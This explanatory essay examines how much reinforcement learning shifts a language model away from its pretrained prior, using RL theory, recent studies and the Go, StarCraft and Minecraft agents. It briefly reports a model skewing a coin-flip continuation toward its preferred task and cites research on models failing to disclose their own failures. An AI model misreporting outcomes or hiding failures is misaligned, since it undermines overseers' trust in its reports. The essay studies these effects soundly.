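# How much reinforcement learning it takes before pretraining stops anchoring a model's behavior

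## The question and four ways to measure it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers usually train it in two stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict text that people have written, which ties its behavior to human writing. During post-training, developers make the model useful, increasingly through reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely, so the model's behavior becomes tied to whatever earns a high score.

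Nobody has established how much reinforcement learning (RL) a model can undergo before its pretraining on human text stops governing its behavior, and researchers have not agreed on a unit for the answer. The question has some practical importance for predicting what AI assistants will do. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a pretrained model can simulate many characters and that post-training mostly selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On that view, people can predict an assistant's behavior fairly well by reasoning about it as a human-like character, but only to the extent that pretraining still shapes that behavior.

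### What pretraining leaves behind

A pretrained model assigns a probability to any text by multiplying its predictions for each token given the tokens before it. For a text of three tokens, a, b and c, that comes to

$$P_\theta(abc) = P_\theta(a)\; P_\theta(b \mid a)\; P_\theta(c \mid ab)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights. Pretraining adjusts them to make the corpus probable. In the notation of the RLHF Book's *Definitions* (an appendix to Nathan Lambert's online textbook on post-training), it minimizes the average of −log P(x) over the texts x in the corpus. The trained network assigns a probability to every continuation of every prompt. These probabilities are the pretrained prior, and anchoring means that a model's behavior still depends on them after RL. The way the network computes the probabilities keeps them all above zero, but many are so small that the continuation would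 never appear in practice.

The RLHF Book compares how a pretrained model and a post-trained model respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no post-training, gives the right name, so it already had the fact, but it then runs on into calendar trivia and scraps of what looks like web-page filler. Tülu 3 405B, which is post-trained, gives the name and the dates of the president's two terms, then stops.

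### How RL changes the probabilities

An RL run repeats a short loop. The model receives a prompt and generates one or more rollouts, each a complete attempt at the task. A scorer assigns each rollout a reward. The scorer may be a second network that imitates human preferences or an automatic check of whether an answer is correct or a test passes. Rewards from automatic checks are called verifiable. An optimizer then changes the weights to make high-scoring rollouts more likely.

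The mathematics fits in two lines. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model, which RL researchers call the policy, gives answer y to prompt x, and R(y) for the reward. The expected reward J is the sum of π(y|x)R(y) over all possible answers. Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, the gradient of J is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

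This is the policy gradient. The term ∇log π is the direction in weight space that makes answer y more likely, and the reward determines how far to move along it. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trainers in practice subtract a baseline from R, such as the average reward on the same prompt, so that better-than-average answers gain probability and worse ones lose it.

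The prior enters through the factor π(y|x) in the sum. Each possible answer contributes in proportion to how often the model already gives it, and since trainers estimate the sum from a finite batch of rollouts, an answer that never appears in the batch contributes nothing. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for reasoning models, also compares several rollouts on one problem with their own average. If all of them fail, every difference from the average is zero, and *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) derives that the gradient is zero too. The gradient is also zero when every rollout succeeds.

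In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models to produce one exact movie quotation about a box of chocolates, a deliberately silly task with an essentially all-or-nothing reward. Qwen2-7B produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time before RL and 99.9% of the time afterwards. Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000 samples before RL, and its rate was still 0.00% afterwards.

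One of two ways around the obstacle is to give partial credit. On a single competition mathematics problem, Clay and colleagues raised a model's success rate from 3.9% to only 10.2% with a right-or-wrong reward, but to 92.2% with a reward that also gave credit for intermediate steps. They conclude that a sufficiently dense reward can teach behaviors that the starting model almost never produces. That seems too strong for this experiment, because the model already solved the problem 3.9% of the time. When they first trained a version of the model down to 0% on the problem, it stayed at 0% even with partial credit, though it did collect more of the intermediate rewards.

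The other way is generalization. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on nine million synthetic puzzle games, so the researchers knew the prior exactly. In the games, a familiar tool usually works (a key on a chest), but after repeated failures the player does better to switch to the other tool. In one run, the model never tried switching on one of nine types of obstacle, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit of switching after failure from the other obstacles. The rule that RL cannot reinforce what the model never samples therefore applies more to skills than to particular actions, and the boundaries between skills are not always obvious beforehand.

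### From light fine-tuning to training from scratch

Light preference tuning of a language model is at one end of the range. Trainers keep a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference model and subtract a penalty from the reward for departing from it. The best policy under this penalty is the reference model's distribution with more weight on high-reward answers, so it retains the prior by construction.

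The from-scratch agent is at the other end. It starts from random weights and sees no human examples. The standard example is AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Marks and colleagues remark that such a system has no meaningful pretraining prior. It can still learn because a random player facing a copy of itself wins some of the time, so it gets useful reward from the start. Random strings of tokens, by contrast, solve essentially no mathematics problems. Language models therefore need the prior to start learning at all, which makes it harder to say when it has stopped anchoring their behavior.

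Current reasoning models lie somewhere in between. Their training often has no explicit penalty for moving away from a reference model. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, the 2026 training recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have none. Even without the penalty, training begins from the starting model's weights, and that model generates the first rollouts.

### Four candidate measures

RL compute share is the fraction of a model's total training compute that goes into RL. For DeepSeek-R1, an early and influential reasoning model, the RLHF Book reports 147,000 GPU hours of RL after 2.8 million GPU hours of pretraining, which makes the share about 5%. A drawback is that the share also depends on how much pretraining the model had. If the same RL had followed a pretraining run ten times as large, the share would have been about 0.5%.

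KL divergence is a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit of KL divergence is the nat, about 1.44 bits. To estimate the divergence, trainers sample answers from the trained model, compute the log-probability of each under the trained model and under the reference model, and average the difference. Lambert describes the result as the optimization distance a run has used, but warns that it is not a true distance, because its value depends on the direction of measurement. Suppose a behavior goes from 1% of answers to 50% and nothing else changes. The divergence from the trained model to the starting one is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) = 1.61 nats, while in the opposite direction it is 0.64 nats. A KL figure also means little without the prompts and a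 note on whether it is per token or per answer.

Reward information is the number of bits that the reward can convey to the model. A pass-or-fail reward on a task with success rate p carries at most −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits per attempt. That is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time and 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time. A standard run by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues had 102,400 attempts, so its rewards could convey at most 102,400 bits, or 12.8 kilobytes. The actual amount is lower in GRPO, which gets no training signal from groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

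The last candidate is the number of optimization steps, each of which updates the weights using a batch of data. The same run used 512 attempts per step, so its 102,400 attempts took 200 steps. Steps are easy to count, but how much each one changes the weights depends on the learning rate and the batch.

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Two copies of the same starting model go through RL, one on arithmetic that the model already gets right half the time and the other on proofs that it completes once in a thousand attempts. Both runs last 1,000 steps, use the same amount of compute and end at 99% success. For simplicity, RL in this example moves probability only between right and wrong answers.

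| | Arithmetic run | Proof run |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization steps | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| RL compute share | 5% | 5% |
| Success rate, before and after | 50% to 99% | 0.1% to 99% |
| KL divergence, trained model to starting model | 0.64 nats | 6.8 nats |
| Most information in an early reward | 1 bit | 0.011 bits |

The two runs used the same number of steps and the same amount of compute, but the proof run moved ten times as far in KL divergence, and at the start each of its rollouts provided about a ninetieth as much information. Suppose the reward were instead for answering in Latin, which the starting model also did once in a thousand times. Every entry in the proof column could stay the same, even though the model would have learned to switch languages rather than to write proofs reliably.

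The measures also diverge in real runs. In an OLMo-2-7B run that Lambert presents, with no KL penalty and about a million rollouts, the reward climbs while the KL divergence rises for a time and then fluctuates, so distance does not grow steadily with steps. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues divided the same 102,400 attempts into groups of different sizes, keeping the number of steps the same. Nine runs in ten learned to switch tools with groups of 4 or 16, but only one in ten did with groups of 256. Neither compute nor step count could have predicted this difference. The expected number of groups containing at least one success with the new behavior, calculated from the starting model before any RL, did predict it. Runs with about 35 such groups expected had even odds of learning to switch. Of the four measures, reward information is the closest to this count, though they are not the same.

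Theoretical results are mixed on how steeply the amount of RL needed rises as the starting probability falls. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) proves, for a toy problem and a simple linear model, that the number of RL rounds needed grows only with log((1−p)/p), where p is the share of the pretraining data that spells out its reasoning. Cutting p from 1% to 0.01% roughly doubles that logarithm. But each round can include any number of rollouts. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) counts reward evaluations instead, and shows that in the worst case any method that learns from final outcomes may need exponentially many of them to improve much on the base model.

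### Three meanings of "anchored"

The measures describe how much RL has happened or how far the probabilities have moved, not whether the model is still anchored. "Anchored" also has at least three meanings, which people tend to confuse.

It can be a claim about novelty, that everything the model does after RL is something the starting model already did at least occasionally. The usual test is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1−p)^k. A problem that the starting model solves once in a thousand attempts has a pass@8 of 0.8% and a pass@256 of 23%, so the same ability can look absent or present depending on k. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) follows 3,795 problems on which all eight initial attempts failed. During training, the model solved about 65% of them at least once.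 Some of those successes probably came only from having more tries, and eight failures don't show that the ability was missing at the start.

Larger values of k help, up to a point. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), RL lowered the pass@256 of a model with 1.7 billion parameters from 0.512 to 0.483, which looks like a loss of range in exchange for reliability. At 4 billion parameters, pass@256 rose from 0.633 to 0.642. But more than a fifth of the larger model's answers ran past the length limit before RL, compared with 1.2% afterward, so part of what it learned may have been to finish within the limit. *TailSFT* (2026) suggests choosing a k close to the number of rollouts that RL will use, because pass@k then indicates how often training will find anything to reward.

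Even a careful pass@k measurement describes only the start of a run. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that the model samples from itself as it changes, so its chance of finding good answers also changes. That chance can rise or fall. Partial credit can bring a distant behavior within reach in stages. In the puzzle games, however, the useful switch was very rare to begin with, and RL cut its probability by a quarter to a half because the model kept earning rewards with the familiar tool.

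"Anchored" can also mean that human habits persist in reward-neutral behavior, such as tone or choice of language, which can vary without changing the score. The test is to measure that behavior on the same prompts before and after RL. Marks and colleagues give several examples of persistence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" when asked why humans crave sugar. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced expressions of panic while playing Pokémon, which seem to go with worse play. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly encourage such emotional language, and inheritance from human text is the natural explanation.

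They also report a case that is harder to classify. Outside the usual chat format, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a text in which a coin flip decided between a task it tends to choose and one it tends to avoid. It wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time, whereas its pretrained base model typically gave the two about equal odds. Post-training had changed a behavior that it presumably never rewarded, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of the rest of post-training.

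Behavior that the reward neither favors nor penalizes may also drift by chance. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) describes continuing RL from ten shared mid-run states, with and without a constraint that holds the model near an anchor. Keeping the constraint cut the variation in how often models disclosed their failures by more than half, but lowered the rate of solved tasks by about 0.04. This would be a clear example of drift in neutral behavior only if training neither rewarded nor penalized disclosure.

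In the remaining, counterfactual sense, pretraining anchors behavior if a different starting model would have ended up somewhere else after the same RL. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) treats this dependence as established, since changes to the pretraining data alter which behaviors post-training amplifies. Clay and colleagues tested it directly by shifting the model's prior before RL. Qwen3-1.7B as released went from 0.5% to 10% on the movie quotation. A copy first trained up to 14% reached 98.7%, and a copy trained down to zero stayed there. All three runs used the same algorithm and reward, so the difference in results came from the starting model.

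It might not have done so with a longer run. In the puzzle games, when the pretraining data showed the useful switch in only 1 of 232 relevant decisions, no run learned it with the standard amount of RL. With four or eight times as much, 15 of 20 runs did. A starting model can therefore determine the outcome at one amount of RL and lose most of its influence at several times that amount. This is about as close as the controlled evidence comes to a threshold. Near the boundary, some runs learned the switch and others with identical settings didn't, so comparing two starting models with one run each would prove very little.

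A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. The hypothetical Latin-speaking model constantly uses a language that its starting model almost never used, but it may still apologize and make jokes exactly as before.

No agreed threshold exists for any of the three. Marks and colleagues say the extent to which post-training only elicits what pretraining put there is "very poorly understood." They did not find that their human-like model of assistants predicted behavior any worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this was an impression, and they expect that much larger RL runs could weaken its predictions. A reader of *the persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that in the scenario *AI 2027*, RL starts to have a significant effect as it overtakes pretraining in compute. That compute-share threshold is a guess made for a forecast.

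There may be no single amount of reinforcement learning at which pretraining stops anchoring a model's behavior. The figure of 35 successful groups comes from one puzzle world and one training recipe, and it changed when Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied the recipe. Runs needed two to three times as many successful groups with a lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer, and about one and a half times as many with a strong KL penalty. A figure that varies this much within one toy experiment is unlikely to apply to a frontier model, where the prior is unknown and thousands of behaviors start from different probabilities.

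## Go: agents trained with and without human games

The board game Go is a cleaner case than language because one laboratory, DeepMind, trained strong programs for it both with and without human examples. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more territory wins. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody found rules of thumb good enough to program by hand, so Go programs had to learn the game, at first from databases of games and later by self-play. DeepMind built several versions of AlphaGo between 2015 and 2017. AlphaGo Master bears most directly on anchoring, because it began by imitating people and then went through a great deal of RL.

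### AlphaGo: imitation, then self-play

DeepMind trained the first AlphaGo in two stages that resemble a language model's. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe a first stage of pure imitation, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network takes in a position s and assigns a probability p(a|s) to every legal move a. Each update shifted its weights σ in the direction

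$$\Delta\sigma \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a \mid s)}{\partial \sigma}$$

where a is the move that the human player chose. On games held back from training, the network predicted the human move 57.0% of the time. The best result from other research groups was 44.4%.

For the second stage, DeepMind copied the weights into a new network and had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, the update for every move was

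$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

Here z is +1 if the player who made the move won and −1 if that player lost. This is the policy gradient again, and it differs from the imitation update only in the factor z and in who chose the moves. According to the slides *Article Overview Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks*, this stage took only one day on 50 GPUs and used 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games. The resulting network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of their games.

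The finished program chose its moves with Monte Carlo tree search rather than directly from either network's output. The search tries out many continuations and keeps statistics on each move. At every step, it adds each move's average result so far to a bonus proportional to P/(1+N), then follows the move with the highest sum. P is the move's prior, meaning the probability the network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The prior therefore guides the search at first and loses influence as evidence accumulates. For example, a move with a prior of 40% that the search has tried 99 times gets the same bonus as an untried move with a prior of 0.4%.

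Silver and colleagues found that the imitation network supplied better move probabilities (P) for the search than the stronger RL network did. They guessed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one. However, a network trained on the RL network's games worked better for judging who was winning. Human habits persisted in the first AlphaGo because its engineers built the imitation network into the search, so their persistence doesn't tell us whether more RL would have removed those habits.

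This version beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015. A larger successor, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016.

### AlphaGo Zero: targets from search

AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop in which the search teaches the network. A single network outputs move probabilities p and a value v, its estimate of who will win. In each position the program runs 1,600 simulated continuations guided by that network. The share of simulations that went through each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favors much stronger moves than p does. The program picks its move from π, plays the game to the end against itself and records the winner, z. Training then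 minimizes

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a) \log p(a) + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term makes v a better forecast of the winner, the second pulls p toward π, and the third keeps the weights θ small.

The second term is the same kind of loss that language models minimize in pretraining. DeepMind used almost the same formula to train a comparison network on human games, setting π to 1 for the human player's move, so that this network learned to imitate people rather than the results of its own search.

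Training on search results moves a network away from its prior very differently from a policy gradient, which weights each possible action by how often the model already takes it. Suppose the network gives a winning move a 1% chance, every other move loses, and a search raises that move to 60%. Training toward the search result pushes the network's raw score for the move up by the difference, 0.59. A policy gradient would push it up by 0.01 × 0.99 on average, about a sixtieth as much. But the search has to try the move first, and the bonus for exploring a move depends on the prior. DeepMind therefore mixed random noise into the probabilities at the start of every search, with a weight of one quarter, so that any legal move might be tried.

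The first run took about three days and comprised 4.9 million games and 700,000 network updates, each on 2,048 positions. DeepMind used 64 GPUs and 19 CPU servers for the updates. The trained program then beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0, running on one machine with four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) against AlphaGo Lee's 48.

That score is weak evidence about the effect of human data, because the two programs differed in too many other ways. DeepMind measured the effect of some of these differences in Elo, a scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Switching from AlphaGo Lee's type of network to AlphaGo Zero's added more than 600 points, and merging AlphaGo Lee's two separate networks into one added around another 600. All the networks compared were trained on the same fixed set of self-play games, so none of that gain came from dropping human examples.

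### AlphaGo Master: a human start and heavy RL

AlphaGo Master allows a much closer comparison with AlphaGo Zero. It used the same kind of network, the same search and the same RL algorithm, but DeepMind first trained its network on human games. In January 2017, Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. DeepMind trained a second AlphaGo Zero with a deeper network for 40 days, using 29 million games and 3.1 million updates of 2,048 positions each. This version beat Master by 89 games to 11.

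| | AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Zero, second run |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Trained on human games | Random |
| Input to the network | Included handcrafted features | Stones on the board, with recent history |
| Judging positions during search | Network and fast simulated games | Network alone |
| Length of RL | Probably about a month | 40 days |
| Hardware in the match | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs |
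| Elo rating | 4,858 | 5,185 |

DeepMind's papers give no count of games or updates for Master. The estimate of a month comes from a footnote by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the paper that introduced AlphaZero. AlphaZero is a more general version of the same method. At Go it overtook AlphaGo Lee after eight hours, and the footnote adds that Master and AlphaGo Zero ultimately trained for 100 times as long. That would be 800 hours, or 33 days, which roughly fits the 40 days for AlphaGo Zero. (Counting updates instead gives 16.5 million, more than five times the true number for AlphaGo Zero, so the footnote presumably refers to time.)

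Several things besides the human start could therefore explain the 327-point gap. AlphaGo Zero may have trained longer. Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* reports that it passed Master after 21 days, so it would have been about as strong as Master if training had stopped then. AlphaGo Zero may also have had a bigger network, since the description of Master doesn't make clear whether it had 20 or 40 blocks of layers. The handcrafted features and fast simulated games could have helped Master or held it back. Some of the gap could also be chance, because there was only one program of each kind.

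Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, that it was strong because the limits of human knowledge no longer constrained it. Satinder Singh, a computer scientist quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), said the results suggest that AIs based on RL can do much better than ones that rely on human expertise. Master fits neither reading well, because it began with human expertise and still beat the best professionals in every game, at a level more than 1,100 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee. Its human start may have affected its style, but clearly did not limit it to human strength.

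Master is near the from-scratch end of the range by compute. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run gives a rough estimate. It played 4.9 million games of about 150 moves each, and each move took 1,600 simulations with about one network evaluation apiece, for a total of some 1.2 trillion evaluations. The updates processed only 1.4 billion positions. An imitation stage with the same number of updates needs no search, so it would use less than half a percent as much compute, even if processing a position for an update takes three times as much compute as evaluating it. If Master's RL was on a similar scale, its RL compute share was above 99%, compared with about 5% for DeepSeek-R1.

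Reward information is harder to interpret here. A win or loss conveys at most one bit, so the 29 million games of AlphaGo Zero's second run yielded at most 3.6 megabytes. But the network also learned from search probabilities, which the program itself computed for every position from the rules of Go, so each game provided far more information than its result. DeepMind published no figure for the KL divergence between Master and its imitation-trained starting model. The closest available evidence is how well the various networks predict human moves.

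### Human moves without human examples

RL does not necessarily pull play steadily away from human habits, so how well a network predicts human moves is an unreliable sign of anchoring. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues measured this kind of prediction on professional games. The network trained on human games, most of them by amateurs, gave its highest probability to the professional's move in 54.3% of positions. AlphaGo Zero's first network, which had never seen a human game, did so in 49.0%, and the deeper network from the 40-day run did so in 51.3%.

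Self-play alone thus came within three percentage points of a network trained to predict human moves. The stronger of the two self-play networks was also closer to professional play, although its greater depth might explain some of that. A high rate of agreement with people is therefore weak evidence that a program still depends on human data. Better evidence would be a higher rate of agreement than that of a from-scratch agent of similar strength. Master is the obvious program to test, but the published comparison doesn't include it.

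Joseki are standard exchanges of opening moves in a corner, worked out by Go players over time. AlphaGo Zero found five common ones through self-play, including the small avalanche and the knight's move pincer, without being given any of them. After 10 hours of training, it favored a weak corner sequence that it later gave up. By 47 hours it most often played the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also use, and it later came to favor a previously unknown variation.

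AlphaGo Zero learned Go in an order that only partly matched how people learn it. After three hours of training, it was greedily capturing stones, much as a beginner does. But it learned ladders only much later, though these long capturing sequences are among the first things people learn.

Chess provides a similar result. Silver and colleagues examined the 12 most popular human openings, each with more than 100,000 games in an online database. AlphaZero discovered all 12 by itself and played each frequently during training.

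### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

A program might choose human-looking moves for reasons unrelated to how people think about the game. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human ideas inside the network.

Their main tool was the linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a concept from the network's internal activations. They took many of the concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose evaluation rules encode human knowledge, and wrote 116 others, such as whether a piece is pinned. They then tested the probes on positions from human games. A score of 1 means the probe recovers the concept perfectly, and for a graded concept 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average. Early in training, probes could barely recover Stockfish's overall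 evaluation of a position, but after 64,000 updates they scored above 0.75 from the tenth layer on. For many concepts, probes did better on the activations than on the raw board, so the network was computing something relevant to those concepts and not just copying its input.

McGrath and colleagues chose AlphaZero partly because it had not trained on human data, which could easily explain earlier findings of human-like concepts in other neural networks. When they repeated the analysis on a second AlphaZero training run, human-like concepts developed in a remarkably similar way. In both chess and Go, some human knowledge is apparently useful enough that a strong player will tend to learn it from the rules alone.

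A probe shows only that a concept correlates with the activations, so the network may be using something else that usually accompanies it. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard or impossible to recover. McGrath and colleagues also found that AlphaZero did not retrace the history of human chess. It first valued positions mainly by counting material, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

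Probes for human concepts also can't reveal ideas that people don't have. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looks for such ideas in AlphaZero and reports features in its games that are absent from human games. Four top grandmasters then studied example positions to see whether people could understand and apply the new concepts. AlphaZero's knowledge overlaps with human knowledge but also includes ideas that people had not reached.

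If a language model still reasons in recognizably human ways after a great deal of RL, pretraining may still be anchoring it, or it may be that any system good at the task would reason in much the same way. We can't tell which explanation is right from the resemblance alone.

### Was Master still anchored?

The novelty test is whether the trained program does anything that its starting model never did. This test is almost useless for single moves in Go, because there are at most 362 choices, counting passing, and even an imitation network will occasionally make an odd one. Longer sequences are more informative. Silver and Hassabis credit AlphaGo with novel techniques in its games against Lee Sedol and against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. The version that beat Ke Jie was called Master. Training both versions on human games first did not prevent originality. But an imitation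 network might also be able to produce a technique that is new to professionals. Checking this would require sampling the starting network many times and counting how often the technique appears.

Reward-neutral behavior is scarce in Go. One example is the custom of placing the first stone in the upper right corner, which can't affect the result because the board is symmetrical. A network trained on human games might learn this habit and keep it through any amount of RL, but AlphaGo's training data included rotated and reflected copies of each position, which would have removed the habit before RL began. The margin of victory is a better place to look for human influence, since a half-point win earns the same reward as a large one. If Master kept some of the human tendency to play for larger wins, it would show in its winning margins.

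Only the counterfactual test, whether a different starting point would have led to a different program after the same RL, applies directly to the comparison of Master and Zero. The two programs did end up different, but their RL also differed. A proper test would require training several programs from weights pretrained on human games and several from random weights, with identical inputs, networks and compute. If moves differed no more between the two groups than within each group, the human start would have stopped mattering. The similarity between McGrath and colleagues' two AlphaZero runs hints that such convergence is possible, though both runs began from random weights.

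### Limits of the analogy with language

Language model developers are less likely to drop human data than the history of Go suggests, even once RL works well enough, because Go differs from language modeling in several ways.

AlphaGo Zero was given the exact rules of Go, so it could simulate play from any position and score the result without error. Searching ahead this way improved its play even after training. Without search, the network from the 40-day run had an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program. A language model can often run a test or check a final answer, but it can't reliably simulate how a reader will take a paragraph or how a research project will turn out.

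Go also has a single win condition, so developers can reward exactly what players want, which is to win. Most writing has no such score, so developers must reward a proxy for quality. Self-play also keeps the difficulty right automatically, because the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner.

The last difference changes what it means for an agent to resemble humans. A good joseki is good whether or not anyone has played it, so self-play can rediscover it. The word "horse" means what it does only because English speakers use it that way, so an agent trained from scratch on mathematics problems would never arrive at it. Such conventions also matter in games where a player has to cooperate with people, such as Diplomacy. Language models trained on chess games are an intermediate case, because they go through a language model's two training stages but play a game with clear results.

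Human-looking strategies after heavy RL are weak evidence of anchoring because the task may require them, but human-looking conventions are stronger evidence. For example, if a model still writes its reasoning in ordinary English after long RL on mathematics, and nothing in the reward favored English, the habit almost certainly came from its starting model.

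## StarCraft, Minecraft and Diplomacy: agents tied to human play

AlphaGo Zero lost little by training without human games, because it could rediscover much of what people know about Go through self-play. The same approach has failed in other games. For the video games StarCraft II and Minecraft and the board game Diplomacy, researchers started agents from human play and then kept them close to it during RL, usually with a KL penalty. They also trained versions without the penalty and versions without human data. Comparing these versions shows what the human starting point contributed and how easily RL could destroy it.

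### AlphaStar: 44 days of RL with a penalty

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, each chosen from about 10²⁶ possibilities. DeepMind's agent AlphaStar reached the top league and placed above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to imitate people by predicting every action in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. The network also received a summary of the player's strategy, including the first 20 buildings and units. They then trained it to imitate play from a smaller set of 16,000 games won by much stronger players. The resulting agents ranked above 84% of human players before any RL.

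RL then ran for 44 days, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Each agent started with the imitation network's weights, and a KL-divergence penalty discouraged it from departing from the imitation policy throughout the run. In some games, the agent earned extra reward for following a strategy summary taken from a human game. Some of its training opponents were periodically reset to the imitation weights, so it kept facing human-like strategies.

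DeepMind tied its StarCraft agents to human play because useful strategies in the game are hard to find by trial and error. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft and handles them badly. Using aircraft well takes thousands of correct actions in a row, which random exploration will almost never produce. An agent that stays close to human play keeps trying aircraft because people use them.

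Vinyals and colleagues tested each use of human data in a smaller experiment. On their Elo scale, a program that never acts is rated 0 and the game's built-in Very Easy opponent is rated 418.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation without RL | 936 |
| RL from the imitation weights | 1,020 |
| RL from the imitation weights, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategy summaries | 1,540 |

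RL added 464 points to the imitation-trained agent's rating with the penalty but only 84 without it, so most of the benefit of RL depended on staying near human play. Even without the penalty, starting RL from the imitation-trained agent gave a rating 871 points higher than starting from random weights. The ratings don't measure how closely the agents still played like humans.

The experiment used one map, one match-up and 10 billion steps. In the full run, DeepMind's hardware processed about 50,000 steps a second for each agent, which comes to roughly 190 billion steps over 44 days. An agent without human data might have done much better with 19 times as much training.

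The same figures give a rough estimate of AlphaStar's RL compute share. AlphaStar made a decision about every 370 milliseconds, or around 1,600 in a ten-minute game. At that rate, the human recordings contained about a billion decisions for each of the game's three races (playable factions). Even ten passes through them would have taken only about 5% as many steps as the RL. RL therefore probably used more than 90% of the compute, a share much closer to AlphaGo Master's than to DeepSeek-R1's 5%.

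Some human habits seem to have survived. The interface let AlphaStar select groups of units anywhere on the map more flexibly than people can, and target places outside its camera view more precisely. Vinyals and colleagues report that it did not seem to exploit these abilities, and they attribute this to the human prior. They relied on the judgment of a professional player on their team rather than a measurement. The penalty still allowed some change, since the mix of units AlphaStar built shifted over the 44 days.

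### Minecraft: losing skills before they earn a reward

In Minecraft, players gather materials from a world made of blocks and craft them into tools. OpenAI's agent learned the game from about 70,000 hours of online video (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022, *Video PreTraining (VPT)*). The videos didn't record which keys the players pressed, so the researchers trained one network to infer the key presses, using 1,962 hours of play by contractors whose inputs they had recorded. That network labeled the online videos, and a second network learned to imitate the labeled play.

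The RL task was to craft a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes, a task that usually takes a proficient player more than 20. The player has to turn logs into planks, planks into sticks and a crafting table, and so on through wooden, stone and iron tools. The agent earned a reward for each item along the way, with larger rewards for later items.

In Minecraft, an agent that began RL with random weights received almost no reward. Collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, which an agent pressing keys at random would manage about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. An agent that started from the pretrained network and trained with a KL penalty learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces but never to smelt the ore, and its reward reached about 13.

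The best agent had an extra round of imitation training on early-game videos before RL with the penalty, and its reward reached 25. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of attempts, found diamonds in almost 20% and crafted a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal managed 57%, 15% and 12%.

When Baker and colleagues removed the penalty from this last setup, the agent learned to obtain only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. These are worth at most 4 points in total, and the agent could already obtain all of them before RL. Progress stalled after 100,000 of about 1.4 million episodes.

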